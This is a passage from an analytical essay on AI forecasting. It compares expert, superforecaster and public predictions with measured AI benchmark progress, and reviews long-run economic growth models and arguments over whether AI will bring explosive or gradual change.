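| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |

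The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, they put six milestones too early and six too late. In the 2022 survey, all nine milestones that had been reached came sooner than the median forecast. That count overstates the experts' error, because every median in that survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have come late. But eight of the nine came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If the experts had been well calibrated, that should have happened to at most about three of the 32 milestones.

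Three of those nine milestones had already happened when the experts answered, including the poker one, which they expected to take another five years. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many experts had no worked-out view and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable. If "about six years" always sounds right for a fairly hard problem, someone asked in 2016 will say 2022 and someone asked in 2022 will say 2028. The median date moved back three years between the surveys, half the shift this habit would produce. The experts' answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 they gave a median of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do so in every occupation.

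The experts expected some milestones too soon, particularly laundry and Angry Birds. AI has a long history of such forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### Forecasters with good records

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, predicted AI scores on standard tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%.

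Accounts of the contest and its follow-up disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that superforecasters were furthest off, and that they kept underestimating progress in the second year while machine learning researchers improved. It also says that the best-calibrated predictions came from Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website.

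A much larger test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that they worked through four stages over four months, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to give arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions out of 172 whose answers it now knows. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

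| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

The four results were not independent, because any advance that made AI better at school competitions would probably help it in the olympiad too. The four misses are therefore closer to one or two large surprises than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 3 in 100,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates and about 2 in 1,000 based on the experts'.

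Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. In all these cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

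Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or a rule that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, though not the trend rule.

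People's accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so it doesn't show whose long-range views to trust. One of the questions for 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### A year as seen by enthusiasts

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the survey, describes the respondents as mostly junior in the field and very bullish. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The starting values in this table are those for late 2024, except that the revenue figure relied on data from August of that year:

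| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software (%) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Cybench, security competitions (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 |
| OSWorld, using a computer (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics (%) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 |
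| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem (%) | about 0.4 | 2 | 0.625 |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecast for SWE-bench was too high, though flaws in the test may explain this more than the limits of AI do. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions, which would make a score of 88% very hard to reach honestly.

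The revenue forecast was the worst miss in dollar terms, and it came from people who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The error was partly due to an old baseline, as the true revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue rate alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

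However, they expected far more public concern than there was. Some thought that job losses and fears about safety would move AI up the list of national worries, but by the end of 2025 it had hardly risen.

The survey is also evidence against motivated reasoning as a general explanation for low forecasts. Three-quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, yet most of them expected such machines soon. The respondents were unusual in that they read a newsletter about AI progress, but their answers show that people can expect something they fear.

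### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will question experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still expected substantial progress, including a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040.

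At least one of the panel's short-range forecasts was much too low. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

The panel has since raised its expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but hardly changed among the public.

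In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than the experts, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected an AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours in 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. All three groups expected a model to manage tasks of three to three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

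If AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median date for it is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

*A major flaw* (2025) criticises the wording of a question that asked panellists to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It argues that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also corrected its report after a critic found a mistake in how it had presented some of the answers.

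In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute extended the trend on its own benchmark in a straight line and got about one year. By July 2026, the accuracy of several models was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A small difference could remain, but Cowen's estimate was much closer than Silver's.

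The superforecasters may have been less confident about this than the institute's summary suggested. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the matter.

### Why a forecast comes out low

A forecaster who doesn't know what AI can already do will usually start too low. This explains the laypeople's answers about poker in 2017 and the experts' answers about poker in 2022. Some people who gave slower forecasts for SWE-bench were also working from an old score of 55%, when the latest was almost 72%. Such people may still have a good idea of how fast AI improves. If their forecasts became accurate once a researcher told them the current figures, not knowing those figures would be enough to explain their error.

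Superforecasters also tend to give dramatic events low probabilities, because most such events don't happen by the date in the question. Their 2.3% for olympiad gold was a bad forecast, but it may have come from a generally sound policy, since the same caution helped them elsewhere in the tournament. Forecasters this cautious should raise their estimates as evidence arrives, and the superforecasters on the panel have done so.

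Other wrong forecasts look like ordinary error rather than an assumption that the present will continue. Some people expected direct air capture to grow many times faster than it did, and others expected AI revenue to triple. Both groups expected a lot of change but got the amount wrong.

Someone would show static-world intuition if they knew the latest figure and the recent trend but still expected little change, and couldn't say what would stop it. The Cybench forecasts come closest to this. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen people gave and found that some had only described the test as hard, without extending the trend. Others gave a specific reason for a low forecast, that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking.

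An experiment could separate these explanations better by showing everyone the same rising series, but telling some people that it measures AI progress and others that it measures crop yields. If both groups forecast the same slowdown, ordinary trend damping would be enough to explain the low forecasts for AI. If the AI group forecast a larger slowdown, researchers could then ask whether people disliked where the trend was heading or thought that machines were bound to stop improving.

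### Does the standard keep rising?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop saying a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. If they are right, people's baseline for AI would behave like the baseline for temperature that Moore and colleagues estimated. It would lag the technology by a few years, and each new system would soon seem ordinary.

None of the forecasting surveys measures this. The panel's ten-point scale offers some indirect evidence, because its examples, such as electricity, stay fixed. Experts and superforecasters gave AI higher ratings as it improved, so their standards had not risen fast enough to offset the progress. But they were rating AI's future importance, and someone could think AI is as important as electricity and still find the latest model dull.

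Definitions of human-level AI have also varied. The experts in Meikle's comparison had considered machines that match a typical person in most professions, while the panel's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical profession. Different researchers wrote these definitions for different purposes, so the difference isn't evidence that anyone's standard has changed. Researchers could test for a change directly by showing people the same conversation with a 2023 chatbot every year and asking how impressive they find it. If the ratings fell, people's standards would have risen.

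### Has progress passed its inflection point?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR reported in 2025 that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, just as plausibly. They put the curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025.

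Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favors their curve, as they acknowledge, because they chose it to minimize that error. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an early model that can do only seconds of work and a recent one that can do hours. Ge and colleagues' method gives almost all the weight to the recent models.

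The S-shaped curve also implies a ceiling, equal to twice its value at the supposed inflection point in June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives it a horizon of 214 minutes. If the curve had reached no more than that by June, its ceiling is at most about seven hours. In May 2026, METR added the Mythos preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of at least 16 hours, so progress didn't level off where the curve implied.

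Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model. It treats a system's ability as a product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve. The reasoning curve is still climbing as the base curve flattens, so their product can look exponential for years. In the fit, the base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026, so the Mythos result in May can't distinguish between them.

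Later measurements may not decide it either, because METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A model that could do a month's work might score little higher than one that could do three days' work, and progress would look like a plateau. METR needs longer tasks before a flat line on its chart would be good evidence that progress had slowed. The 80% horizon is shorter, so it is easier to measure for now. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every four months.

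Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, but say they wanted to show how fragile that forecast is. In their second model, progress levels off unless there is another advance as large as reasoning. They don't think the data can show how likely that is, and leave the question to experts in the field.

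## Which stretch of the past is the right comparison for AI

Ge and colleagues disagree with METR about a curve that covers only six years. Forecasts of what AI will do to the world economy can draw on far more history, and they depend heavily on where that history starts. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* shows this with two charts of the same figures for world output. The first begins in about 1950 and looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the natural forecast is that growth will continue at about the same rate. The second begins in 5000 BC, and its line keeps getting steeper.

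The recent past gives good reason to expect steady growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. World population is growing by about 1% a year, and this rate falls to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Poorer countries grow faster, but only until they catch up. This suggests world growth of 2.5% a year or less.

### Growth modes

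The economist Robin Hanson divided history into periods, each with its own constant doubling time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, used De Long's estimates of world output, with different population figures for the time before 10,000 BC. He joined an old way of growing to a new one with this formula:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new parts of the economy, each growing exponentially, and *a* sets how abruptly the new part takes over. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson put the growth of animal brains before the human periods, as a rough guide to what came earlier:

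| What was growing | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 |

If another period follows and speeds up growth by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But a simpler model, which adds four exponential terms, fits the data almost as well. It splits the industrial era into two smaller accelerations, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. The choice of formula can therefore change the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred.

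The timing is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also counted the doublings another way and got 2067 and 2075.

Hanson's formula has overpredicted growth since he published it. It implies that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Including De Long's factor of four, as Hanson's data do, would raise the actual figure to about 2.3. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. His caution seems right, because the pattern rests on two changes in human history and a third that relies on data about animal brains.

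### A growth rate that rises with size

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did without separate periods. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, let growth depend on the size of the economy. In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ allows for depreciation. B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B were zero, growth would be steady apart from the shocks. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

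An equation like this reaches infinity on a definite date. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. If we ignore shocks and depreciation, each doubling would take 68% as long as the one before, so the next would take 13 years, the one after that nine, and the one after that six. The infinite series of doublings would take only 41 years in total, so output would become infinite in 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because his fitted equation implies faster growth than the world has recently had.

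He doesn't believe output can be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it might grow much faster, perhaps through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes to the model, simulated output shot up and then fell to zero.

The early data are weak, as Newberry and Guinnane found. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400. But when he lowered or raised every figure in line with its estimated uncertainty, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. That test covers errors that all run in the same direction, but he could still have the shape of early growth wrong, since he filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that incomes rose with population.

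The equation does worse on recent centuries, where the data are better. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated what might come next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. All four values since 1990 were low. Roodman's technical paper shows growth falling further behind the model at each data point since 1960. With data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031. The same test on De Long's figures gave 2022. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the 2031 estimate to 2047.

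An older forecast shows the risk of extrapolating this kind of curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar one to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, with the exact day evidently chosen as a joke. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

That fall may explain why growth sped up for so long but hasn't risen since 1880. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one theory can account for both. For most of history, more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that new ideas take more and more effort to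 find, so it takes a growing population just to keep growth steady.

On this account, the right comparison depends on whether AI systems will be able to do the work of researchers, which the curves alone don't show. If AI systems can do that work, extra output can once again buy extra minds, and the 10,000-year record becomes a better comparison than the last 150 years. Otherwise, the last 150 years are the better comparison.

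Even the recent record may not show growth at a constant percentage rate. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. Yet Philippon also finds that the yearly amount itself grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On his reading of history, growth would slow in percentage terms but could occasionally jump.

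### Growth that can't last

Karnofsky also argues that present growth must end. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years at that rate, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky therefore expects the economy to stagnate, to grow explosively until it soon reaches physical limits, or to collapse.

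Some readers objected that value needn't use up matter, since a better song takes no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky replied in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. His original essay had already granted that an economy worth several of today's world economies per atom is imaginable, but said it would need a far more radical change in human life than any so far. Granting this does little to weaken his case against business as usual, because such a world would be very different from today's.

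If he is right about the limit, fast growth is rare. At most about 82 centuries could grow as this one does, while *Homo sapiens* has already lived through some 3,000. But the calculation doesn't show when growth will end, or that the end will be dramatic. By 2100, growth of 2% a year would make the economy a little over four times as large, which the supply of atoms could easily support. If growth started at 2% and the rate halved every hundred years, the economy would level off at about 18 times its present size, and no generation would notice much of a break.

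Karnofsky thinks this kind of slowdown is possible but not the most likely outcome, because the long-run curve has been accelerating. His case for explosive growth therefore depends on Roodman's curve and on what AI can do, and the argument about atoms doesn't support it. Other readers replied, in effect, that the matter could wait a few thousand years. He answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at such charts as an observer billions of years old would. To that observer, present growth has only just begun. This is a good way to see how unusual the period is, but it doesn't help with personal planning, such as deciding on a pension.

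### The case for faster research

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start from how fast AI is growing rather than from the history of output. They estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a model of given ability needs roughly a tenth as much computing power to run each year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies of such a model to run each year.

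Suppose AI one day contributes as much to research as all human scientists do, and each contribution counts as 1, for a total of 2. A year later, the human part would be 1.04 and the AI part 25, so total effort would have grown 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on electricity and chips to slow this growth, but they think AI research effort could still grow just over tenfold a year for a decade, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years. They also see roughly even odds that AI systems that improve AI software would set off a self-sustaining acceleration. This would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance, and the pattern would have to hold through many doublings.

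To convey the pace, they imagine the century from 1925 squeezed into its first decade. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev.

The weakest step in the argument is from more thinking to more progress. Suppose a drug company spends 60% of a project on thinking and 40% waiting for trials. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would go 2.5 times as fast, and any further speedup would require less time spent on trials. For a tenfold speedup, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of the original time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. Better thinking might reduce the number of trials needed, but nobody knows by how much.

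### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier inventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" but don't mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, they separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. They regard most recent progress in generative AI as invention, with a little innovation. Narayanan presented the work with a slide saying that AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades."

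*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay published in September 2025, stresses how poorly people can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. This is a fair objection to predicting the future from AI capabilities alone, but it also counts against confident forecasts of slow change.

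Critics dispute the comparison with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with them, because something quite new can also begin gradually. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscles, and asks what they would move to if AI took over mental work too. Its author interprets Narayanan as expecting systems much like AGI within a few decades. If that reading is right, the two sides disagree more about timing and the speed of adoption than about where AI is heading.

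They are also partly talking about different parts of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's law firms have clients, regulators and old habits. An AI company that uses its own model to write the next one doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company. AI research could therefore speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changes at the pace of electrification, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about software even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about law firms.

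### What economists and others forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, put numbers on the disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast American GDP growth, first taking everything into account and then on the assumption that AI progresses rapidly by 2030. In that rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them, and shrinks years of research into months or days. These are the median forecasts, in per cent a year:

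| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Few of the economists expected AI to stop improving. On average, they put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, but the chance of rapid progress at only 14%. Their 2.5% forecast is also higher than the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts for the next few years.

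The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging the effects of powerful AI, because in the rapid scenario it might arrive only at the end of that period. The later ones are more useful. Even if machines have outdone people at most tasks for 15 years or more, the median economist still expects growth of 3.5% a year, a rate the United States exceeded after the Second World War. A century of growth at 1.7% a year multiplies income per person by 5.4, and fitting that into a decade would require growth of 18% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse write about technology and not GDP, so this isn't their forecast, but the gap between 18% and 3.5% shows how much their view differs from the median economist's.

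Bottlenecks could justify the economists' caution. As AI makes some things very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever it can't speed up, which increasingly limits how fast the whole economy grows. Participants mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure. Karger and colleagues told them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Still, the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, which removes several of the usual bottlenecks.

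Attachment to a familiar range could produce the same numbers. In Harvey and Reimers's experiments, people's forecasts leaned towards rates of change they seemed to know from experience, and participants in this survey also cited historical base rates. A forecaster who starts from 2.5% and adjusts upwards may stop as soon as the figure looks bold. But habit alone would not explain why opinions varied so much in the rapid scenario. The median AI expert gave a range of 2.3% to 9.3% for 2045–49, and some experts expected growth above 10%. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

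An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. The survey gave participants historical data, so researchers could show some forecasters growth since 1980 and others growth since 1820 or 10,000 BC, then ask both groups about the same scenario. If the groups' forecasts differed greatly, they would depend heavily on the historical range people had in mind. Researchers could also ask which tasks AI would still not be doing in 2045 and how much people would spend on them, then calculate the growth these answers imply. If a forecaster's answers implied that growth could reach 8% but the forecast was 3.5%, the bottlenecks they expected would not fully explain the low forecast.

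### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Karnofsky complains that almost all news and analysis takes business as usual for granted. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns planners against settling on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Both may be right about people's habits, but a habitual belief can still be true, as it was for the farmer on the Nile.

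Hanson makes a subtler appeal to psychology. He says his forecast might seem too fantastic to take seriously, except that forecasts of earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic. This is a good reason not to reject a forecast merely for sounding absurd, but it doesn't justify accepting one, because people could have used the same argument to defend von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population.

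People who expect a transformation may have biases of their own. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes a genre of "speculative non-fiction" about AGI that offers sweeping visions of a changed society. A story in which everything changes within ten years is more exciting than one about gradual change, and it lets readers feel part of the most important events in history. Employees of AI companies may have joined because they already expected AI to matter, and many would profit if it did. How much any of this affects people's forecasts is unknown.

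The idea of an approaching explosion isn't new either. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" (Fisher and Severini 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini think that today's dispute about AI is largely about such views of history, and that both sides rely more on metaphors and rules of thumb than on technical knowledge. They put the heavier burden of proof on those who call a transformation inevitable. That seems fair, but many people claim only that it is likely, which requires less proof.

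Finding a bias does change how much a forecast should count. Suppose a reader gives faster growth a 20% chance and then hears an economist predict steady growth. If economists predict steady growth 90% of the time when it is coming and 30% of the time when growth is about to speed up, the reader should lower the 20% to about 8%. Now suppose the reader learns that this economist would have predicted steady growth 95% of the time in either case. The reader should then ignore her forecast and return to 20%, but her bias is no reason to go higher. Likewise, if an enthusiast would predict explosive growth whatever the facts were, the reader should ignore his forecast and stay at 20% rather than go lower.
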